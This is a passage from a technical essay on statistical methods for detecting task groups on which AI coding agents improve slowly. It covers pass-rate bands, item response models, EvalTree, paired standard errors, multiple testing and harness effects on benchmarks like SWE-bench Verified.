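Such bands describe a benchmark well, but using them to measure the same models is circular, because the hard tasks are by definition the ones on which those six models scored low. This affects one of Kim and colleagues' comparisons. With reasoning switched on, three of the six models scored between 10.5% and 35.8% on 19 tasks from the hard band, but between 60.0% and 65.3% on 19 hard tasks from the original, English-only Terminal-Bench. Kim and colleagues took the gap as evidence of differences in multilingual ability. But the three models'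 failures had helped to select the first set of tasks and probably not the second, since the original benchmark is older than all three models.

The circularity is worse when the question is how fast a group improves. The six models include an older and a newer model from each of three companies. If all three older models always failed a task and all three newer ones always passed it, half the runs would pass and the task would count as medium. The hard band can't contain the tasks on which models improved most, so progress in that band will look slow even if no slow subclass exists.

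Basing the bands on the older model alone causes the opposite error. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and we label the 50 or so it fails "hard" and the rest "easy". A successor with the same ability would solve about half of each band, so the score on the hard band would rise from 0% to about 50% and the score on the easy band would fall from 100% to about 50%.

Using some runs to define the bands and the others to measure success removes this effect of luck, but it doesn't restore the tasks that pooling moved out of the hard band. Restoring them requires defining the bands with results from models outside the comparison, or with something other than results.

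### Predicting difficulty from a task's structure

In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) tested whether measurable properties of a task predict success. They used 45,769 tasks from 1,553 projects, averaging 4.8 runs per task. The agent solved about half the tasks on every run and a third on none.

Al-Haque and Johnson described each task with 54 numbers. Thirteen describe the human fix, such as how many separate places it edits. Fourteen describe the repository (the project's collection of files), such as its size and how deeply its folders are nested. The other 27 describe the wording of the instructions, such as how many pronouns a sentence contains. They trained a predictor made of 400 decision trees on 80% of the tasks and tested it on the rest.

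The predictor's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.863. AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success, in this case a task the agent had solved at least once, above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Properties used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions | 0.599 |
| Repository | 0.839 |
| Human fix | 0.846 |
| Repository and human fix | 0.861 |
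| All 54 | 0.863 |

The three most influential properties were the number of lines the fix deletes, the number of separate places it edits and the average distance between those places. Higher values of each lower the predicted chance of success, as do larger and broader repositories. One task from the website generator Nikola has a moderately sized fix but a predicted chance of only 1.3%, partly because the repository has many top-level folders. Wording had more influence on predictions for tasks of average difficulty. For 70% of these tasks, at least one property of the wording was among the five most influential properties.

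Some of this accuracy may come from recognising projects. Al-Haque and Johnson divided the data by task, so most projects probably appear in both the training and the test data. A repository's size and folder structure nearly identify it, so a predictor could learn that tasks from a certain project tend to be easy without learning why. A test on projects missing from the training data would show how much of the 0.863 is due to this. The method also needs the human fix, so it can't sort tasks that nobody has solved.

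The main limitation for measuring progress is that every run used one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, in one harness. The results show what this agent finds hard, but not how fast any group is improving. Al-Haque and Johnson suggest dividing benchmarks into quarters by predicted difficulty and reporting a score for each. The sorting would not use other models' results, so comparing two later generations within each quarter would avoid the circularity of pass-rate bands.

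They also suggest fitting the predictor separately to different agents to see what makes tasks difficult for each. Doing this for successive generations of models could reveal a slowly improving group of tasks that nobody had named. For example, if needing a widely scattered fix lowered the log-odds of success by 1 for an older model and by 2 for its successor, the log-odds for tasks with scattered fixes would have risen by 1 less than for otherwise similar tasks.

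### Combining many agents and many tasks

Item response models use the results of many agents at once. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) adds task properties to such a model in two stages. The first stage estimates an ability for each agent and a difficulty for each task from a table of which agents solved which tasks. The second keeps those difficulties fixed and fits a formula that predicts them from the tasks' properties. For a new task, the formula gives a difficulty, and subtracting this from an agent's ability gives the log-odds of success.

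The properties include 15 ratings by AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 read each task with its tests and solution and rated, for example, how much specialised knowledge the task requires and how hard a solution is to check. GPT-5.4 explored the code and rated, among other things, how widely the fix is likely to be spread across it. Ge and colleagues also tried embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

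They tested the method on tasks left out of the fit, and then on whole benchmarks left out. The tasks in GSO, one of the four benchmarks, involve making software faster. The table shows the AUC for predictions made with the 15 ratings. The lower reference uses only each agent's or model's average success rate. The upper reference comes from an item response model that had already been fitted to the results it was predicting.

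| What was left out | Average success only | With the 15 ratings | Results already seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| Tasks from SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| Tasks from GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| Tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| All of GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

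The ratings close about half of the gap between the two references for SWE-bench Verified tasks, and about a third in the other rows. The ratings therefore leave out much of what makes a task hard for AI agents. These AUCs aren't comparable with Al-Haque and Johnson's 0.863, which comes from a single agent. With many agents, a predictor can reach about 0.7 using only each agent's overall strength.

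Ge and colleagues also split each agent's ability into a part for the AI model and a part for the harness:

log-odds of success = model ability + harness ability − task difficulty.

This matters for measuring progress because newer models often run in newer harnesses. If the same models and harnesses appear in several combinations, the fit can separate their effects. It can then predict results for combinations that nobody has run, and its predictions had an AUC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified.

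The data often allow only a rough split between the effects of the model and the harness. Bulut found that 93 of the 111 models in the public SWE-bench Verified runs appear in only one harness, so a good result could be due to either. In the 35 runs where models and harnesses do overlap, the model accounts for 81% of the variation in ability, the harness for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. The pairing can still matter in individual cases. With an agent from the software company EPAM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its best result in that group, 53%, but GPT-4o had one of its worst, 26%.

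The formula also assumes that a harness raises the log-odds of success equally on every task. But the harness that raised GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench Verified helped almost only on tasks under an hour. An equal gain on the one-to-four-hour tasks would have meant about five more solutions out of 42, but the counts differed by at most one. With so few tasks, this could be chance. Still, changing the harness between two generations can make progress on one group of tasks look slow, and subtracting a single harness effect wouldn't correct for it.

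### Why one ability per agent can't represent a slow subclass

All of these item response models give each agent a single ability, so a rise in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task. The models can represent a late subclass by giving its tasks a higher difficulty, but they can't represent a slow subclass, because its gap from the other tasks would have to widen as agents improve. Predicting the difficulties from task properties doesn't change this.

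If a benchmark contains a slow subclass, its fitted difficulty is a compromise between the older and newer models' results. Suppose an older model has an ability of 0, a newer one has an ability of 2, and most tasks have a difficulty of 0. In a small slow subclass, the log-odds of success rise only from −1 for the older model to 0 for the newer one. The fit gives the subclass a single difficulty of about 1.6, which matches its total number of successes but neither model's success rate.

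| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks | 50% | 88% |
| Slow subclass, actual | 27% | 50% |
| Slow subclass, fitted | 17% | 60% |
| Actual minus fitted | +10 points | −10 points |

The differences in the last row are called residuals. In a slow subclass, they tend to be positive for older models and negative for newer ones. In a late subclass, they should stay close to zero. Residuals can help researchers find groups that nobody has named. Researchers can calculate them for every task, then look for what the tasks that shift from positive to negative have in common.

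Another option is to estimate both a difficulty and a slope for each task, so that one unit of ability raises the log-odds of success more on some tasks than on others. Bulut tried this on the 473 SWE-bench Verified tasks that some but not all of the runs had solved. Separate slopes fitted the results better than a single slope, even after a penalty for the additional parameters. Bulut kept the single slope for the main analysis because the method for separating models from harnesses requires it. The abilities from the two versions correlate at 0.995, so the choice hardly affects how agents rank, but it matters for finding a slow subclass, which would consist of tasks with low slopes.

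A low slope or a strange pattern of residuals doesn't prove that a task belongs to a slow subclass. *Fantastic Bugs* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses similar signs to find invalid questions. If a single ability explains the results, certain statistics for each question should fall within expected ranges, and experts review the questions that fall outside them. A task can also have a low slope because its test accepts only one function name that the task never states, which makes success depend less on ability. Someone has to read the tasks to tell a slow subclass from a set of faulty tasks.

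A third option is to estimate a second ability for each agent. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes the general form, in which ability is a list of numbers and each task has a weight for each number, but the paper itself estimates one ability per model on each of eight benchmarks and then examines how these abilities vary together. Tasks that draw on two abilities at once, as most programming tasks probably do, could distort the results.

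An analysis that only counts distinct abilities can miss a group of tasks on which agents improve slowly. If agents' ability on one group always rose exactly half as fast as their general ability, the two would be perfectly correlated, and the analysis would find only one ability. To find the slow group, we would have to plot both abilities against release date on a common scale.

The most direct option is to add a term for the subclass and the date:

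log-odds = ability − difficulty + δ × t × g,

where t is the agent's release date in years, g is 1 for tasks in the subclass and 0 for the others, and δ is estimated from the data. If ability rises by 2 units a year and δ is −1, the subclass improves at half the normal rate. If δ is zero, the subclass is at most late. When nobody has named a subclass, g can be a measured property, such as the number of places the fix edits, and the fit can estimate a separate δ for each property. Bulut's statistical method could accommodate such a term and would give a standard error for it, but the published analysis doesn't include one.

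### A check on 67,000 results

All of these methods need results for individual tasks, which most leaderboards don't show. AIMS, a research group at Stanford University, collects them in its *Measurement Data Bank*, which holds 92.1 million responses from 270 benchmarks. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page has a table showing whether each of 134 agents solved each of 500 tasks.

AIMS fitted an item response model with one ability per agent to 80% of the entries and predicted the other 20%. The AUC on the predicted entries was 0.941, almost as high as the 0.946 on the entries used for the fit. This looks like strong evidence that one ability per agent is enough to predict the results, and so that the benchmark has no lagging group.

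But AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. In the example above, the fitted success rates in descending order are 88% (other tasks), 60% (slow subclass), 50% (other tasks) and 17% (slow subclass). The corresponding actual rates are 88%, 50%, 50% and 27%. No pair is in the wrong order, so the AUC is as high as it could be, even though the fit does not detect the slow subclass. A high AUC shows that strong agents mostly solve the tasks that weaker agents solve, plus others, which would also be true of a benchmark with a slow subclass.

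Residuals from the same table would be a better test. The steps would be:

1. Add a release date to each agent and one or more properties to each task, such as the estimated human time or the number of places the fix edits.
2. Fit one ability per agent and one difficulty per task.
3. Divide the agents into an older and a newer half.
4. For each group of tasks, compare the actual number of successes in each half with the number the fit predicts.

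The 45 tasks estimated to take over an hour account for 6,030 entries, or 3,015 for each half of the agents. If progress on these tasks were as slow as on the subclass in the example, the older agents would have about 300 more successes than predicted and the newer ones about 300 fewer. If progress were only late, both differences should be small. The same calculation works for any other property and for groups that an algorithm has proposed.

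The results would need careful reading because, as AIMS's textbook chapter *Data* explains, each row of such a table is a combination of a model and a harness, so a trend over time mixes the two. The files can also contain errors. Bulut excluded two runs, including a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported score of 69.6% whose file marks every task as unsolved. Comparing each agent's total with its reported score catches such cases, but most of the runs Bulut examined have no reported score.

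Public data also tend to lag behind the best models. The highest score among Bulut's 166 runs, which go up to September 2026, is 79.2%. Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% in other tests by then. The public runs therefore can't show whether progress on the hardest tasks was slow or came late during the large gains of mid-2026. Twenty-seven of the tasks were not solved in any run, so the data can't measure progress on them.

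Other tables have gaps. The LiveCodeBench table covers 72 models and 1,055 problems, but older models attempted only the 713 or 880 problems that existed when they were tested, so only newer models have results on the newest problems. A group made up mostly of those problems has no earlier success rate to compare with, and a simple average by date would mix changes in the models with changes in the problems.

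### Letting an algorithm propose the groups

The methods above still require somebody to choose the properties. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, have a language model describe the skill each task requires and then build the groups from these descriptions, in four steps:

1. A language model reads each task with its solution and writes a short phrase describing the skill required.
2. Another model turns each phrase into an embedding, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
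3. A clustering algorithm divides the tasks into between two and ten groups of similar skills, choosing the number that separates them best. It then divides each group in the same way, which produces a tree.
4. The language model writes a description of each group, working from the smallest groups up to the whole benchmark.

EvalTree then searches the tree for weaknesses, starting from the top. At each group, it tests whether the success rate is significantly below a threshold chosen by the user. With a threshold of 50% and the usual 5% significance level, a group of 20 tasks is significantly below the threshold if the model solved five or fewer. EvalTree reports a group as a weakness only if all its subgroups of at least 20 tasks are also significantly below the threshold. Otherwise, it continues searching among the subgroups. For example, if a model is bad at algebra overall but good at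 basic arithmetic, EvalTree searches the subgroups of algebra and may find that the weakness is in abstract algebra.

On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of those about counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those about geometric relationships that require trigonometry. Zeng and colleagues also applied EvalTree to DS-1000, a set of data science problems in Python. They trained a small coding model on new problems that targeted the weaknesses EvalTree had found. The model improved more than when the new problems were based on a general description of the benchmark or on weaknesses found by two other methods, so the groups seem to reflect real gaps in the model's abilities.

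A weak group can also point to a fault in the evaluation. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, EvalTree found a group of conversations in which GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low. Many of them contained toxic requests, and voters had preferred models that complied over models that refused. In a coding benchmark, flawed tests could similarly make a model look weak on a group of problems.

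The method's main weakness is that it groups tasks by how a language model describes them. Each task also belongs to only one branch, so tasks that require different skills but share a property, such as a fix that spans many files, may be scattered across the tree. Structural properties are a better way to find such groups. Zeng and colleagues also test many groups without correcting for the number of tests, leaving the choice of threshold to account for it.

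### From a low level to a low rate

EvalTree looks for low success rates, so it can't distinguish a slow subclass from a late one. It may even flag the wrong group. In the following made-up example, two successive models attempt the same two groups of 100 tasks, and the threshold is 65%.

| | Older model | Newer model | Gain in log-odds | Flagged by EvalTree for the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
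| Group A | 20% | 50% | 1.4 | yes |
| Group B | 50% | 60% | 0.4 | no |
| All other tasks | 50% | 80% | 1.4 | – |

Group A is behind the other tasks but improves as fast as they do. Group B improves more slowly, but its success rate isn't low enough to stand out. A few model generations later, group B would be the larger problem.

Finding group B only requires changing the search. The tree can stay the same for every generation because it comes from the tasks and their solutions, not from the models' results. The search would test whether each group's gain in log-odds is significantly below the gain on all other tasks, instead of testing the group's success rate against a threshold. It would then apply the same test to the subgroups, to separate a slow skill from others in the same branch. Both models should run in the same harness, because otherwise the search might find the tasks on which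 the harness matters most.

Gains in log-odds are undefined at 0% and 100%, and they understate progress in groups of mixed difficulty. Residuals from an item response model avoid both problems because they compare the number of successes with a prediction based on each task's difficulty. The difficulties should be estimated from the results of agents other than the two being compared. Otherwise the model would be partly fitted to the results it is meant to predict, and a slow group would look more normal than it is.

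A search through dozens of groups will also turn up some that look slow by chance, and the one that looks slowest will usually look slower than it really is. Measuring it again on tasks that weren't part of the search corrects for this. Zeng and colleagues did this for low success rates, building the tree from some of the tasks and assigning each of the others to the branch with the most similar skills. Success rates on the new tasks assigned to weak groups were generally below the threshold too, so the search alone didn't produce the weaknesses. Confirming that a group is slow would require the same test with two generations of models.

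## How much data does it take to show that a group is improving slowly?

If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 42 similar tasks, it will solve 21 on average, but any number from 15 to 27 would be unremarkable. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error of the success rate,

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the success rate and n the number of tasks. For 42 tasks at 50%, it is 7.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 15 points, in each direction. (The one-to-four-hour band of SWE-bench Verified has 42 tasks.)

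*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula by treating the tasks as a random sample from a much larger population. A claim that AI improves slowly on a kind of work also covers tasks outside the benchmark, so it has to allow for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes. Someone interested only in those 42 tasks could ignore that source of error.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula usually gives error bars that are far too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred tasks. For a model that solves all 42 tasks, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail a similar task. The Wilson interval, which Dan and colleagues use for SWE-Bench Pro, avoids this problem. It runs from 92% to 100% for 42 successes out of 42, and from 78% to 96% for 38.

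### Comparing two models task by task

If two models each solve about half of 42 tasks and we treat their results as independent, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of about 11 points (7.7 × √2). But the results are rarely independent, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. Comparing the models task by task removes much of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

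Suppose an older model solves 17 of the tasks and a newer one 25. Both solve 15, neither solves another 15, only the older model solves 2 and only the newer one solves 10. The gain is 8 tasks, or 19 points. If b tasks are solved only by the newer model and c only by the older one, the standard error of the gain is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

This gives a standard error of 7.7 points, compared with 10.7 if we ignore the pairing. The 95% interval for the gain is 4 to 34 points. Without pairing, it would be −2 to 40, so we couldn't be confident that the newer model was better.

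*Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* (Luu, 2026) gives a real example from DeepSWE, which ran each of its 113 tasks four times per model. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 on 57 tasks and worse on 22, and they tied on 34. If the two models were equally good, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 10,000 comparisons. Luu still considers the result useless for choosing a model, because almost none of the tasks resemble Luu's own work. More data from the same tasks would make the comparison more precise but wouldn't fix that problem.

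Showing that a group improves slowly requires another subtraction, because we have to compare its gain with the gain on other tasks. The errors of the two gains combine as

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

Suppose a second group of 42 tasks gained 13 tasks, or 31 points, with the same standard error of 7.7 points. The first group gained 12 points less, but that difference has a standard error of 10.9 points and a 95% interval from −9 to 33. Gains of 8 and 13 tasks are therefore weak evidence that the first group improves more slowly.

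### How many tasks would be enough?

Researchers often plan for 80% power, which means that a test at the 5% level would detect a real difference four times out of five. For a comparison of two models on the same tasks, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of tasks required as

N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²,

where δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of one model's result minus the other's. When we compare the gains of two equally large groups, each group needs twice this number. The table applies the formula to a 10-point difference in yearly gain between models released a year apart, with success rates near 50%.

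| The group is compared with... | Models' results independent | Models' results correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| another group of the same size | 785 tasks per group | 392 tasks per group |
| a much larger set of other tasks | 392 tasks | 196 tasks |

The last column is probably more realistic. In 40 comparisons of language models, Kotawala found that tests that ignored the pairing needed a median of 2.15 times as many tasks as task-by-task tests, which corresponds to a correlation slightly above 0.5. Even so, with 42 tasks in the group and 458 others for comparison, we could reliably detect only differences of about 23 points or more.

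A shortfall of 10 points a year grows to 20 points after two years, and detecting it then takes a quarter as many tasks as after one year, as long as neither group gets close to 0% or 100%. By the same reasoning, METR's study of maintainer acceptance would have needed about two and a half times as much data to reliably detect the shortfall it estimated, 9.6 points a year.

Running each task several times also helps. If the chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, Miller calculates that two runs per task reduce the variance of the success rate by a third and four runs by half. But no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the uncertainty from the choice of tasks remains.

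A few runs can be misleading. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu tested a setting called "caveman mode", which makes a model write tersely to save tokens. The mode seemed to cut the cost by 69% after two runs of one programming task, but the estimate fell to 26% after 50 runs.

Related tasks provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. If 42 tasks come from seven projects, six from each, and results within a project correlate at 0.2, the variance doubles and the standard error rises from 7.7 to 10.9 points. Miller found that accounting for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions refer to the same passage.

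### Can the top of SWE-bench Verified be ordered?

The uncertainty also affects comparisons on all 500 tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the top thirty entries on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of July 30, 2026. The top two each solved 396 tasks. Task-by-task tests found no significant difference within any of the 29 pairs of neighbouring entries. The median pair was one task apart in total score, but there were 61 tasks that only one of the two entries solved. With that many differing results, one entry would have to lead by about 15 tasks, or three percentage points, for the difference to be significant.

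Entries further apart can differ significantly, and Liu and colleagues sort the thirty entries into three rough tiers. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two entries are equally good. On the original SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

Reporting only the harder tasks would make the differences between systems look larger without adding any evidence, because a task-by-task test already ignores tasks on which two systems get the same result. All of the top ten systems solved 285 of the tasks, and none of them solved another 51. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that some but not all of the top twenty had solved, the gap between first and thirtieth place grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no two neighbouring systems differed significantly. Better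 evidence requires new tasks on which the systems get different results.

### Testing many groups

If someone tests 50 groups at the 5% level and none of them really differs from the rest, two or three will appear to differ on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. With 42 tasks per group and a standard error of 7.7 points for each gain, the group with the smallest measured gain out of 50 identical groups would appear to have gained about 17 points less than it really did, on average.

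The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 50 groups, each test has to reach the 0.1% level, and detecting a given difference takes 2.2 times as many tasks. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/50, the next with 5%/49, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

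Such corrections also discard real differences. Among the 435 possible pairs in the top thirty, Liu and colleagues found 194 significant differences without a correction and 41 with Holm's method. If no pair really differed, we would expect only about 22 false alarms, so most of the 194 are probably real. In a search for slow groups, it may therefore be better to treat the uncorrected results as candidates and test them on new data.

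### Selecting tasks because a model failed them

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, and a model has a 95% chance of solving each of 800 of them, a 50% chance on each of another 100, and a 5% chance on each of the last 100. In one run, it fails about 185 tasks. If we publish the failed tasks as a hard subset and run the same model again, its score on them rises from 0% to about 37%, because many of the failures were bad luck.

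Selecting only tasks that the model fails twice reduces the rise to 16%, and requiring five failures reduces it to 7%. A second run of the old model, not used to select tasks, gives a fair baseline for measuring later gains. The rise is an example of regression to the mean, which can also inflate gains on SWE-Bench Pro's 51-task hard split, since Dan and colleagues chose its tasks partly because models had failed them.

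Regression to the mean can also make a group seem to lag and then catch up. Suppose the true success rate on a group rises from 50% to 60% to 70% over three model generations, like the rates on other tasks, but the second model scores only 50% by chance. The group appears to have made no progress, which draws attention to it. If the third model scores the expected 70%, the group then appears to gain 20 points at once. With 42 tasks, a model like the second one would score at least 10 points below its true rate about one time in ten, so a lag that disappears in the next generation may have been due to chance.

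### When the harness changes too

Suppose a model would solve 60% of a group of long tasks, but a token limit stops half of the attempts that would have succeeded, so it scores 30%. If the developers then raise the limit so that no attempts are cut off, the score rises to 60%. Short tasks never reached the limit, so their score stays the same. Comparing the two results would suggest rapid progress on long tasks, although the model hasn't changed. A fixed limit can also make progress look slower than it is, if newer models write more and the limit stops more of their attempts.

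The harness can have a very large effect on a model's score. Liu and colleagues found public results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in nine harnesses, where it solved between 168 and 317 of 500 tasks, a difference of 29.8 percentage points. These results come from different teams and dates, so the harness may not explain the whole difference. Three entries that paired the same model with EPAM's agent solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, which suggests that the agent changed between submissions.

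More controlled tests found smaller effects. Dan and colleagues ran each of three models in three harnesses on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness with the same model on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The success rate did not improve significantly, while token use nearly doubled. With only 50 tasks, the test could have missed a modest improvement.

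A change of harness can look like progress on hard tasks. From Inkling's worst harness to its best, its success rate rose by 22 points on the 51 hard tasks but by only 6 points on the other 591. In log-odds, the gains were nearly equal, at 0.9 and 0.8. Using log-odds would avoid the false impression that Inkling had improved much faster on the hard tasks, but the overall gain would still come from the harness.

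Subtracting a fixed harness effect isn't reliable either. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EPAM's agent solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent, but with Claude Sonnet 4 it solved only 51 more. A correction based on the older model would be wrong by 44 tasks, or nearly 9 points, for the newer one. In Bulut's analysis, adding separate model and harness effects predicted the success rates of untested combinations to within 4 to 7 points. That is accurate enough for a rough ranking, but not to detect a 10-point difference in gains.

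Unreliable grading can also make progress look slower than it is. Luu regraded results from Senior SWE-Bench, which uses a language model to judge whether solutions are "tasteful". About 20% of the official verdicts differed from the most common verdict across ten regradings. If a random 20% of both passes and failures are misgraded, a true success rate of p appears as 0.2 + 0.6p, and a real gain of 10 percentage points appears as 6. Qualities graded by a language model could then seem to improve more slowly than those checked by tests, even if both improve equally.

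### Estimating difficulty from a few models

Item response models can correct for the difficulty of each task, but they first have to estimate it from the results of the models being tested. In the best case, where every tested model has about a 50% chance of solving the task, the estimated difficulty has a standard error of 2/√m in log-odds, where m is the number of tested models. That is 0.58 for 12 models and 0.37 for 30. The error is larger in practice because many models are very likely to solve a given task or very likely to fail it, and their results provide less information about its difficulty.

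In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six AI benchmarks. The estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks gave unreliable results for individual tasks when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Bulut cites their warning that 30 test-takers are too few to recover the properties of individual tasks well. In the simulations in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), adding tasks improved estimates of the models' abilities, but only adding models improved estimates of the tasks' difficulties and slopes.

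Bulut simulated leaderboards with between about 27 and 54 runs, and the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. But these simulations followed the same single-slope model that Bulut then fitted, so they don't show how well the method would work if a slow subclass existed.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated difficulties from 12 models, then re-estimated them leaving out one model at a time. The new estimates correlated with the original ones at 0.97 or more on average. But the two sets of estimates share 11 of the 12 models, so this is much weaker evidence than it seems. Even if every result were random, an average over 12 models would correlate at 0.96 with an average over 11 of them. A more informative test would compare difficulties estimated from two separate sets of models.

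### A reporting procedure

These problems suggest the following procedure for anyone who wants to show that a group improves slowly.

1. **Choose the groups before looking at the results.** State how many groups there are, which difference in gains would matter and how many tasks it takes to detect it. If the groups come from an algorithm instead, report how many it searched.
2. **Publish the result of every run on every task.** Ten of 22 entries on SWE-bench Multimodal give only a total, and Liu and colleagues could identify a single model for only 46% of the Verified entries. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for making such data a standard requirement, and *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a common format and a shared repository. The records should include the harness version, the token and time limits, and the number of attempts.
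3. **Run the old and new models again in the same harness.** They should have the same limits and several runs per task. Because a harness may suit one generation better than the other, it is safer to repeat the comparison in a second one.
4. **Report gains in log-odds with confidence intervals.** If the older model solves a tasks and fails b, and the newer one solves c and fails d, the standard error of the gain is roughly √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) when we ignore the pairing. On SWE-bench Verified, the log-odds gain from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Opus 5 was about 1.1 larger on the one-to-four-hour tasks than on the shortest ones, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 2.8. The interval includes equal rates of improvement, but excludes the longer tasks improving at only half the rate of the shortest. Redrawing the tasks at random thousands of times and recalculating the difference, a method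 known as bootstrapping, takes the pairing into account and usually gives a narrower interval.
5. **Confirm any group found by searching on fresh tasks.** The new tasks must fit the group's definition, and nobody should select them by whether the models in the comparison solve them. If the search suggests that a group gained 20 points less than a large set of other tasks, about 50 new tasks would be enough to detect a real shortfall of that size. It is better to plan for more, because the true shortfall is probably smaller than the one that made the group stand out.
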